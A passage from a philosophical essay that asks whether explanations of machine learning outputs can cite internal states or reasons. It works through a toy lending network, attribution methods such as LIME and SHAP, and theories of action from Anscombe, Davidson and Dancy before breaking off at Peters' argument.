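# Can explanations of machine learning systems refer to internal states or reasons?

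## What we ask when we ask why a model gave an output

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to examples, so nobody has to write out the rules it follows. Lenders use the resulting systems, called models, to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to read scans. Large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text, answer questions and write code. When an applicant or a doctor asks why a model gave a particular output, no programmer can point to the line of code that determined it. The research field of explainable AI, or XAI, developed in response to this problem.

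To explain an output, much of the field looks at the numbers the system computes between input and output. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, counts mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations, among the most important research programmes in AI today. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, think this approach starts from a mistake. In their view, people come to understand a system by acting on it, checking it and repairing it together, and a report on its internals cannot replace that. "Why?" can mean many different things, and distinguishing them helps in judging this dispute. A very small model is enough to show the differences.

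### A network small enough to work by hand

Most current systems are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as successive layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The numbers that neurons pass on are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights are fixed once training ends. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Nobody picks the weights by hand or decides in advance what the neurons in the middle layers will respond to. Here, "internal state" means both the activations and the weights.

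Suppose a lender's network has two inputs, income and existing debt, and two neurons between the inputs and the score:

h1 = max(0, income − debt)

h2 = max(0, debt − 2)

score = h1 − 2·h2

The lender grants the loan when the score is 1 or more. "max(0, …)" means that a neuron outputs zero whenever its sum is negative, and this kink lets networks compute more than straight lines. For an applicant with income 5 and debt 3, h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the score is 2 − 2 = 0 and the lender refuses the loan. If the same applicant had debt 2, h1 would be 3 and h2 would be 0, so the score would be 3 and the lender would grant the loan.

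A large language model uses the same kind of arithmetic. It turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers with billions of weights, and produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. No single step is harder to follow than the steps above, but there are far too many for a person to follow.

### Four answers to one refusal

The applicant asks why the model refused the loan. An engineer could answer that an internal state, h2, was 1. She can check this by intervention, which means changing the state on purpose. If she holds h1 at 2 and sets h2 to 0, the score rises to 2, which is a loan. So h2 made the difference, but by the same test so did h1, because raising it from 2 to 3 with h2 left alone brings the score to 1, also a loan. Even with two neurons, no internal state is *the* cause of the refusal. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and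 Wachter, 2019) draws on philosophy and social science to say that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people ask why this happened and not that. If we compare the refused applicant with the same person at debt 2, the scores differ by three points, two of them through h2 and one through h1.

A loan officer might instead cite an input, the debt of 3. With income at 5, the application would have passed with any debt up to about 2.67. Income mattered too, because an income of 6 would have brought the score to exactly 1. Anyone who can submit trial applications can find this out without looking inside the network.

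The model's training history explains why debt above 2 lowers the score at double weight, which neither answer addresses. Perhaps past borrowers with debts above 2 defaulted more often, or perhaps the examples came from one bad year. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a real text classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% of unseen messages right. For one message, the word "Posting", which came from the message header, weighed heavily in the output. It occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The word's presence explains the output in one sense, but the imbalance in the training examples explains why the word had any weight.

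To justify the refusal, the bank would instead have to explain why refusing people with this much debt is a sound or fair policy. It would cite a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of an action. Whether the bank has a justification for the rule doesn't depend on whether its network picked the rule up by accident or applies it without fail.

US lenders must disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit, but they need not justify them. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on its lending rules, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can state "length of residence", for example, without explaining how or why it counted. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal factor, the lender must name it even if its bearing on creditworthiness is unclear. A "reason"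 in this commentary is therefore only an input that mattered to the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the requirement to notify remains in force after the bureau's 2025 withdrawal of its guidance on complex algorithms and a 2026 rule change.

European law goes further. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a judgment in a case where an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how they were used. It suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, and ruled that handing over the algorithm is not enough. A numerate applicant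 might understand a decision from the three formulas above, but no applicant could understand one from a file of several billion weights.

### Attributions and surrogates

Most XAI methods in everyday use give the loan officer's kind of answer. Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. ("Feature" here means an input variable; in research on the insides of networks it means a pattern of activation that stands for a concept.) A saliency map does this for images, marking each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would move the output. For the refused applicant, the sensitivities are +1 for income and −3 for debt. LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a short linear formula to these outputs, giving the most weight to the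 copies nearest the original. The formula is a surrogate, a simple model that people can read in place of the complex one it imitates. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, and notes how each shifts the expected output. It then averages these shifts over every possible order. The paper proves that only one way of dividing the output among the inputs meets three conditions: the shares add up to the actual output, absent inputs receive nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

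A surrogate can match a model exactly for some inputs and be wrong for others. Near the refused applicant, the formula income − 3·debt + 4 matches the toy network exactly. For someone with income 1 and debt 1, it yields 2, a loan, whereas the network yields 0. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which engineers use every day but which fails at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where the approximation fails can do a great deal with it, but a layperson who takes it for a description of how the system works will make mistakes without noticing.

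Attribution also needs a point of comparison, and the choice can determine the answer. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo that divides the gap between a refused applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the inputs. In the toy model, debt accounts for the whole three-point shortfall if the reference is an approved applicant with income 5 and debt 2. Income accounts for all of it if the reference has income 8 and debt 3, another approved profile with a score of 3. If the reference has income 8 and debt 2, each input accounts for three points. All three calculations are correct, so the question "which input mattered?" is incomplete until someone specifies the comparison. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, make the general point that one decision almost always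 has many explanations.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, raise a stronger objection using a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. When the first input is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. When the first input is 0, the output is −1/2 if the second is 0 and 3/2 if the second is 1. If both inputs are 1, only a change to the first can alter the output, yet SHAP gives the first input 0 and the second 0.25. The first input gets 0 because SHAP averages two effects that cancel. Revealing the first input before the second raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, while revealing it after the second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. A defender can rightly reply that SHAP gives the correct answer to a question about departures from an average. But anyone who takes the zero to mean that the first input did not matter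 has been badly misled, and it is hard to read it any other way.

The problem also arises outside constructed examples. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but not on their order. Home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP.

### Faithful and plausible

The lender's letter might read, "Your income does not cover your debts." This sounds like a typical reason for rejecting an application, but it is false, since the income was 5 and the debt 3. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible when it convinces people and faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, and give the example of a judge who relies on a prediction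 of reoffending because the accompanying explanation seems to show sound reasoning.

People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation reflects the model's computation or only seems plausible. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation reflects the computation either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation.

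To establish that an explanation is faithful, we need a test that it could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a 2018 result of this kind from Adebayo and colleagues, that a method explains nothing about a model if it yields the same explanation after the model's weights are randomly scrambled. In other tests, researchers remove the inputs that an explanation cites and see whether the output changes, or keep only those inputs and see whether the output stays the same. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

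They trace the conflict to the explanations themselves, which often don't make a definite claim. Suppose a lender explains a loan refusal with the word "debt," and the reference values are income 8 and debt 2. If we replace the applicant's debt with the reference value, the loan goes through, so the refusal depended on debt. If we replace the income instead, the loan also goes through, so debt alone was not enough. The explanation is therefore true if it means that the refusal depended on debt, but false if it means that debt was sufficient for it. This diagnosis seems right, and it makes the disagreement less alarming, because a lender can say which reading it means. But faithfulness is still hard to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that explanations would only ever be faithful to a degree, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still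 treats validating faithfulness for language models as an open problem.

Tests on inputs also can't determine what is inside the network. If we replace h2 with four identical neurons, each with weight −1/2 where h2 had −2, every applicant gets the same score as before, so every input-based test gives the same result. But switching off h2 in the original network turned the refusal into a loan, while switching off any one of the four copies leaves the score at 0.5, which is still a refusal. Anyone who explains an output by citing the system's internal states is therefore claiming more than any description of its behaviour contains, and only someone with access to those states can check the claim.

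### The causes themselves, or a text about them

The word "explanation" is also ambiguous. It can mean whatever brought an event about. In this sense, a short circuit can be the explanation of a fire before any investigator arrives. The word can also mean an account of the cause, such as the investigator's report, which consists of sentences that can be true or false and that a reader may or may not understand.

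In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez uses this difference to argue that a claim by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) is either trivial or false. They claim that neural networks are as explainable as anything else in science, because an explanation is still an explanation however complex it gets. On their account, a list of all the weights, together with the input values, explains why a network put an image in a given class. Páez replies that if an explanation is just the set of causes or states that produced the output, known or unknown, the claim is trivial because every output has one. If an explanation is a true text that describes the source of the output, he argues, the claim is false because such a text isn't always available.

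He gives two grounds for calling it false. The first is that many different settings of the weights can produce equivalent models, so nobody can verify which of them generated the output. This is a real obstacle for an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs, but a developer has the file and can print every number in it. The second, stronger ground is that even with all the weights in view, the effect of each input depends on the values of the others through many layers of non-linear steps, and a reader has no way to connect the numbers with anything in the original input. The list of weights would be true, but it would not help anyone understand the output. Mattioli and colleagues describe the same problem as a trade-off between completeness and understandability.

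The dilemma leaves room for explanations that are shorter than the full list. "Had h2 been 0, the lender would have granted the loan" is true, short and far from complete, as most everyday explanations are. Páez regards a network as a mathematical structure and denies that there is any literal causation among its numbers. But a counterfactual sentence like this one does not require literal causation, and he allows that counterfactual accounts suit machine learning better than mechanical ones. His argument does establish that nobody is entitled to assume such sentences exist for a large model. Researchers have to find them, and they try to do so with methods such as circuit tracing, which follows a computation through a network step by step. Páez would give up the word "explanation" and aim at understanding, which he measures by whether people can predict a system, correct it and say what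 would change its output. A surrogate that is only true enough may serve that purpose.

The explanation needed also depends on who is asking. Chalmers reserves "explainability" for explanation to ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the grounds of a diagnosis, and "interpretability" for explanation to theorists. The refused applicant wants to know what debt the lender would have accepted, so she has no use for h2. An engineer who suspects that the network will misjudge some other group of applicants needs h2 and the weight attached to it. A finding can advance interpretability without helping the applicant, so evidence that the public cannot use inner-state explanations does not show that those explanations are false.

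### Three questions about internal states

Suppose the engineer investigates and reports that the application failed because the network registered too much debt. Her explanation combines three claims that each need a different kind of support.

The intervention showed that the internal state h2 makes a difference to the output. The same test is possible in a model with billions of weights, but it is much harder to carry out and interpret.

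Do those states have content, meaning that they are about something and can be right or wrong about it? A person who already knows what the inputs stand for might label h2 "excessive debt", but the network contains only a number that rises when another number passes 2. We cannot determine by arithmetic whether h2 stands for something or merely rises and falls with it.

Are they the system's reasons? A person who turns down a loan because the applicant owes too much has treated the debt as a reason to refuse, whereas the toy network subtracted twice h2 from h1. If that doesn't count as having a reason, the network must lack something, and it is not obvious that a larger network, or one that writes out its reasoning in fluent English, would have it.

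## What makes a consideration someone's reason

Philosophers of action have argued for most of a century about what it takes to treat something, such as an applicant's debt, as a reason. They also disagree about whether a reason can be something inside a person. Nearly all of them had people in mind, but the same questions arise for anyone who wants reasons from a machine. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) examines whether reason explanations can apply to AI systems.

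### Othello's reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason and illustrates them with Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she has been unfaithful. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. Othello has none for the killing, because Desdemona is faithful and infidelity wouldn't favour murder anyway. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which someone acts. Othello's is that Desdemona has been unfaithful, which is false. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why someone acted, in this case the fact that Othello believes she has been unfaithful. A biographer would cite that belief, but Othello is thinking about Desdemona when he decides to kill her, not about his own beliefs.

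A reason explanation cites the motivating reason. What makes it true that a person acted on one consideration and not on another?

### Vanity and the man at the pump

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that when we explain an action by a motive, we cite a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, rather than an event in the person's mind that set the action off. Suppose a man boasts to a stranger out of vanity. On Ryle's account, this means that the boast fits a lawlike pattern in which the man does what he thinks will win admiration and envy whenever he sees a chance to win them. We can say that a glass broke because a stone hit it or because it was brittle, and Ryle held that vanity explains the boast in the second way. Other people can find out that a man is vain by watching him over time.

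A man may boast from vanity only once in his life, which is an obvious difficulty for Ryle's analysis. Donald Davidson thought this criticism might be fair, but he objected that the analysis also relies on a want and a belief that it doesn't explain. Whatever the man's general character, on this occasion he wanted admiration and believed that boasting would get it. Dispositions also usually have some basis in the thing that has them. Sugar's solubility partly explains why it dissolved, but its crystalline structure would explain more. Ryle could accept this and still maintain that we say nothing about such a basis when we call someone vain.

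Elizabeth Anscombe shared Ludwig Wittgenstein's distrust of explanations by inner processes, and began from a question people ask each other. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach "strikingly social". It also looks circular, because we seem to need the notion of a reason to pick out the right sense of "Why?". Anscombe saw this problem and tried to avoid it by studying cases where the question does not apply.

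If someone asks why you knocked a cup off the table, you might answer that you thought you saw a face at the window and it made you jump. You know this cause without having to investigate, but it was not your reason for doing anything. "He killed my father", as an answer to "Why did you kill him?", does give a reason. Both answers mention an earlier event, so the order of events can't distinguish reasons from causes. According to Anscombe, the avenger gives a reason because he thinks of his father's death as a harm and of his own act as harm in return, whereas you saw nothing in the face at the window that counted in favor of knocking the cup off the table.

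The question also doesn't apply when the person can honestly reply, "I didn't know I was doing that." A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. His action is then intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank." Singh explains in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* that the reply "No particular reason," by contrast, accepts the question, just as "none" is a good answer to how much money is in my pocket.

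The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reproduces her best-known example. A man is pumping water into the supply of a house where the leaders of a murderous regime live, and he knows someone has poisoned the source. If we ask him why he is moving his arm, he will say it is to work the pump. If we keep asking why, he will say it is to fill the tank, and then that it is to poison the people inside. Each answer describes the same action more broadly. The pump also clicks out a rhythm, but if we ask him why he is tapping it, he will say he hadn't noticed.

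We explain the arm movement here by its place in a series of descriptions, without mentioning any event in the man's head. Anscombe writes that "a motive is not a cause at all", and that spelling out a person's practical reasoning describes an order, not a psychological process. On Singh's reading, the agent's mind still matters, because the agent has to see the action in light of the reason. But the reason isn't a mental state, and it explains the action by making sense of it.

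The man at the pump also can't make something his aim just by announcing it. Anscombe argues that someone who does one thing to bring about another must treat "but if you do that, the other thing won't happen" as incompatible with acting on that intention. If we tell the man that the poison has lost its strength and he keeps pumping, untroubled, then he was not pumping to poison anyone, even if he told us he was.

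### The reason one had and the reason one acted on

By the early 1960s, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers were convinced that reasons for action could not cause anything. Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) did more than any other work to end that consensus. In his account, a reason consists of a desire or other favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson agreed with Anscombe that a reason makes sense of an action by showing what the agent saw in it, but he thought this was not enough to explain the action.

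Davidson's argument is easiest to see with a person who has two reasons for the same action. Suppose the loan officer believes that the applicant owes too much, and he wants to avoid bad loans. He also believes that she lives in a certain neighbourhood, and he wants to keep people from there out of the bank. Each pair of belief and desire makes refusal look attractive to him, but he refuses her only because of where she lives. He had a reason to do with debt, but he didn't act on it. Davidson held that the reason he acted on differs from the other because only it caused the refusal. He challenged his opponents to find another meaning for the "because" in "he refused because she lives there".

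One argument against treating reasons as causes was that a cause must be distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to turn on the light and turning on the light are connected in meaning. Davidson replied that such connections hold between descriptions of events, not between the events themselves. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, but A still caused B.

Another argument was that causes require laws, and no law says that people with a certain desire always act on it. Davidson agreed that there is no such law, but denied that we need one. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Suppose one newspaper reports a hurricane on page 5, and another reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law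 linking events reported on those pages. Similarly, a desire may cause an action under a neurological law that doesn't mention desires.

That reply matters for anyone looking for reasons inside a system. If Davidson is right, some internal state or event caused the officer's refusal, but a complete account of his neurons might contain no term that corresponds to "wanted to keep them out".

Followers of Anscombe can reply that the two reasons differ in what the officer would do in other cases, such as whether he would refuse an equally indebted applicant from a street he likes, or change his mind on learning that this applicant has moved. A causal theorist will ask what makes it true that he would act that way. Davidson presented his causal view as the best available in the absence of a satisfactory alternative, and that seems the right way to take it. He showed that "because" needs an account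 and that causation supplies one, but not that causation is the only thing that could.

### The climber

Davidson himself found the problem with his theory, which he illustrated with a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hands go slack and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief would have made sense of letting go, and they caused his grip to loosen. But he never chose to let go, and he did not do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which the states that would make sense of an action cause the matching result, but not in the way that intentional action requires.

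In some deviant chains, the deviation occurs outside the agent. In an example that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. We might rule this out by requiring events to unfold roughly as the killer planned. That doesn't help with the climber, because in his case the deviation occurs between the desire and the movement, before he has begun to carry out any plan. Adding that the desire and belief must first make him want to let go right then doesn't help either, since that new desire could unnerve him too. Davidson said that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it.

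Anscombe thought the problem fatal. According to Singh, she traced it to the assumption that reasons and actions are separate items that have to be joined by a cause. *On deviant causal chains* (2009) argues instead that no general criterion is needed. People can tell the climber from a murderer without one because they already know what it is like to act on a desire and to lose one's grip through nerves. But an investigator faced with an unfamiliar kind of system has no such knowledge.

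The climber's desire would also pass the test that picked out h2 in the toy lending network, because without the desire he would have kept his grip. An intervention can therefore show that a state affected what happened without showing that it did so as a reason.

### Reasons as a matter of interpretation

In his later work, Davidson asked how we attribute beliefs and desires to people. An interpreter who meets a stranger has to work out what she believes, what she wants and what her words mean all at once. The interpreter can only start by assuming that she is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of her. On this view, a creature has reasons only as part of a pattern of thought and action that makes sense overall, so it can't have a single reason in isolation.

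Physics does not rely on an assumption of that kind, and Davidson concluded that no strict laws connect mental states with physical ones. He still counted explanation by reasons as causal explanation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*. He reconciled the two claims by holding that every mental event is also a physical event, which physical laws cover under its physical description. Jaegwon Kim and other critics answered that only an event's physical properties would then affect what it causes. If the officer's neurons would have produced the refusal whatever his thought was about, it seems pointless to say that he refused because of a thought about her address. Davidson's defenders have never fully answered this objection.

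Daniel Dennett went further and did not require a separate inner cause behind each reason. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he described three ways to predict what something will do. We can work from its physical make-up, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. We can also take the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and predicting that it will act on them. People who play chess against a computer do this when they ask which move would be best for it, without knowing anything about its program. According to Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range of cases. The pattern in the behaviour is real even if there isn't a separate inner state for each belief.

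Ned Block's counterexample is a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an astronomically large table. We could predict its replies very well by taking the intentional stance, yet most people feel that such a machine has no reasons for anything it says. Dennett could correctly answer that no such machine could exist in our universe, but that doesn't quite remove the feeling that how the machine produces its replies should matter.

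In the two-reason case, Dennett's view is far from Davidson's 1963 position. Suppose two officers would decide every possible application the same way, but different internal states cause their decisions. Dennett holds that there is no further fact about which of them acts on debt, whereas on Davidson's 1963 view there could be one, and someone might discover it by examining those states.

### Is the reason the debt or the belief about the debt?

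Davidson identified a person's reason with mental states. This view, known as psychologism, dominated the theory of action until around 2000. Jonathan Dancy made the most influential attack on it. When the officer considers the application, he weighs her debt, not his own state of mind. A man who sees his doctor because he is convinced that the security services are after him is an exception, since he is responding to his own conviction. The oddity of the case shows how rarely people do this.

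Dancy also laid down what he called the normative constraint, that it must be possible to act for a good reason. What moves someone to act must therefore be the kind of thing that could count in favour of the action. If a man gives his cousin money because she needs it, her need counts in favour of the gift, but his belief that she needs it does not. If people's reasons were mental states, as psychologism holds, nobody would ever act on what made their action a good idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologism is now a minority view.

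Othello is a problem for the new majority view that reasons are facts. On this view, he had no reason to kill Desdemona, because she had not been unfaithful, yet he plainly acted on something. Some philosophers say that he acted on a merely apparent reason. Others, including Dancy, say that a false proposition can be someone's reason. They then have to accept that a man's reason for hurrying could be that a shop was about to close even though it wasn't. Peter Unger called that combination inconsistent.

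Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, defends the view that reasons are mental states by looking at how people change their minds. In his example, Mary says, "I go to London because John is there." If she learns that John isn't in London, she unpacks instead of looking for another explanation of why she is going. In a second case, she has been to a lecture on neurophysiology and says that she is going because certain neurons have fired. If she learns that those neurons didn't fire, she still intends to go and looks for a better explanation. Freitag argues that when Mary gives her reason in the first case, she expresses a belief and an intention and shows that the intention rests on the belief, rather than offering a hypothesis about what explains her trip. Since "because" here connects two states of mind, he takes her reason to be the belief.

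He also argues that other people's explanations can't settle what someone's reasons are. "Mary goes to London because John is there" could be true even if John had lured her there by having Julie tell her that Joan was in London. Mary would then be going because of John, but none of her reasons would involve him.

Freitag's test separates giving a reason from explaining oneself, and it would be useful well beyond this debate. His last step is less secure. Dancy can agree that Mary's intention depends on her belief, because opponents of psychologism treat the belief as an enabling condition: without it she could not act on John's being in London, but she doesn't act on the belief itself. One would expect unpacking on either view. Freitag explicitly sets aside the normative constraint, which is still the best argument against him. He also mentions a suggestion that the whole dispute may be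 verbal.

Whether or not this disagreement is verbal, it affects what a search inside a person could find. On both views, the officer must believe that the applicant owes too much if he is to refuse her for that reason, and some state of his brain presumably realises that belief. For Freitag, someone who found that state and identified it correctly would have found his reason. For Dancy, they would have found his *having* of the reason, while the reason itself was the debt, which is in the bank's records and not in anyone's head. An internal state might therefore be the having of a reason without being the reason. On either view, the investigator has to know what the state is about, because a state that caused the refusal but did not concern debt would be neither the reason nor the having of it.

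### How well people know their own reasons

When we ask Mary why she is going to London, she answers at once and without consulting evidence. Philosophers on every side tend to accept such answers when they are sincere. Davidson allowed that they can be mistaken. For example, a man who poisons someone may want both to spare the victim pain and to have him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led him to act. Psychologists have since found that people can be wrong about their reasons in much more ordinary situations.

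Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied that it could have affected them. In another study, people memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to bring particular answers to mind. After learning "ocean–moon", people were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Participants explained their choice by saying Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

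Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and instead explain those judgments with theories about what usually causes them. As evidence, they showed that outsiders who had only heard a situation described tended to give the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that many of these effects show up only when researchers compare groups. A shopper who sees the stockings once, in one arrangement, cannot detect a tendency in the averages. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to if asked at the time, and that many of the studies had asked afterwards about things the participants never attended to. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that shoppers may have gone along the row of stockings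 from left to right and, when they saw no difference, favoured the pair they had looked at most recently. Position would then have influenced their impression of quality, and that impression would have decided the choice, so "I chose the best quality" would be a correct report of the immediate cause.

Anscombe's distinction also makes the result somewhat less troubling. Nobody thinks that being on the right counts in favour of a stocking, so position was a cause of the shopper's choice but not a candidate for her reason. Her failure to mention it shows that she didn't know one cause of her choice. She may still have known what she took to be good about the pair she picked.

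That defence does not work for a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the *other* photograph. Participants noticed about 13% of these swaps at once, and no more than 26% even with later suspicions included. Most went on to explain a choice they had not made. Raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between these explanations and those for real choices. Some participants even cited features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings. The earrings cannot have been a reason, on Anscombe's account or any other, for choosing a woman who wasn't wearing any.

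The researchers called the effect choice blindness. It is less clear how far the effect extends. Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little, and a participant holding a photograph may simply describe what is attractive about the face in front of her. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2013 and had a trained interviewer guide some participants through a description of how they had chosen. Those participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. So people seem to have more access to their choices than they ordinarily use, and a quick answer to "Why?" is weak evidence of that access.

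The loan officer who says he refused because of the debt may be sincere and still be wrong. His manner won't show that he is wrong, just as it didn't for the people holding the wrong photographs. His past decisions might show it, if he has regularly approved equally indebted applicants from the streets he likes.

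## Can a machine learning system have motivating reasons?

We don't need to examine a loan officer's brain to accept that he refused an applicant because of her debts. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that we should usually ask no more of a machine that does the same job. He thinks it is enough to describe the machine's decision in terms of something like beliefs and aims, as long as the description lets people predict what the machine will do in other cases. Baum and colleagues make a stronger claim, that software which recommends decisions can have motivating reasons in a functional sense. In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) replies to both that neither of the main kinds of theory about motivating reasons applies to such systems.

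### The argument from human opacity

Zerilli accepts that even an expert can't untangle how a deep neural network reached a decision, but he thinks human decisions are no easier to untangle. He borrows from the psychologist David Marr the idea that some processes have no description simpler than the full interaction of their parts, and he counts both human judgment and neural networks among them. Yet we let judges and officials explain their decisions by citing a few beliefs and desires. If a machine replaces a parole board and is no more opaque than the board's members were, Zerilli sees no general reason to demand a different kind of explanation. He allows exceptions, such as when engineers have to repair a malfunction.

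Zerilli also thinks short explanations in terms of beliefs and aims have merits of their own. Suppose a town council bans tall buildings. Its members could publish brain scans from the days before the vote, but residents would learn far more from two sentences about what the majority hoped to protect. Because such short explanations are easy to invent, he adds a test. If an explanation cites the factors that actually influenced the system, people who know those factors should be able to predict its outputs for new cases well above chance, and at least as well as people's stated reasons predict what people do.

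His main example is a network that turns 80 facts about a prisoner into a risk score through three hidden layers with 10, 40 and 4 neurons. Its counterparts of beliefs are the facts it receives and the generalisations it acquired in training. Suppose that, very roughly, it rates prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, if they have offended many times, or if they have behaved badly. We can then predict a low score for a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence scores 7. And if the network linked Hispanic heritage with crime, a prisoner could challenge his score while knowing little else about the network.

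But an explanation can predict well and still cite the wrong factor, as one of Zerilli's cases shows. A model might never receive anyone's race and use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. An explanation that cited race could predict the model's scores accurately. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, and it would be valuable to a prisoner who suspects discrimination. It is false, though, as an account of what the model relied on. The loan officer with two possible reasons for his refusal raised the same difficulty. If most applicants from the streets he dislikes are also in debt, either reason will predict most of his decisions.

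Zerilli also cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid as evidence that age and number of previous convictions are enough to predict the output of a commercial risk tool that uses 137 variables. But their main finding was that a formula with those two variables predicts *reoffending* about as accurately as the tool does. Two formulas can be equally accurate about reoffending and still disagree about many people, because they can make mistakes about different people.

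*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves that, for many practical AI systems, no explanation can be both simple enough to interpret and completely faithful. A completely faithful explanation would describe the system's whole behaviour and distinguish it from any other system. The paper recommends explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Critics therefore can't fault Zerilli's explanations merely for leaving things out. But the theorem is about whole systems, so critics can still fault an explanation that misstates what a single decision depended on.

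It is less clear why explanations of this kind should mention beliefs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and it relied on snow in the background because the wolves in its training photographs usually stood in snow. Zerilli renders this as "I believe that snow in an image indicates a wolf". He means that something in the classifier plays a role similar to a belief's when we interpret its behaviour, not that the classifier literally has beliefs. He concedes that the aims of such systems are rather trivial, since a risk tool's aim is just to assign risk scores. He also concedes that an explanation without beliefs or aims would do equally well if it were as short and predicted as accurately. "The output depended on the snow" seems to be such an explanation. So Zerilli has a good case that people can assess many decisions without a full account of the network,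 but that case doesn't require the network to have reasons.

### How giving a reason changes what people do

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Uwe Peters argues that the comparison between people and machines overlooks how giving a reason affects the person who gives it. People who explain a decision tend afterwards to think and act in ways that fit their explanation.

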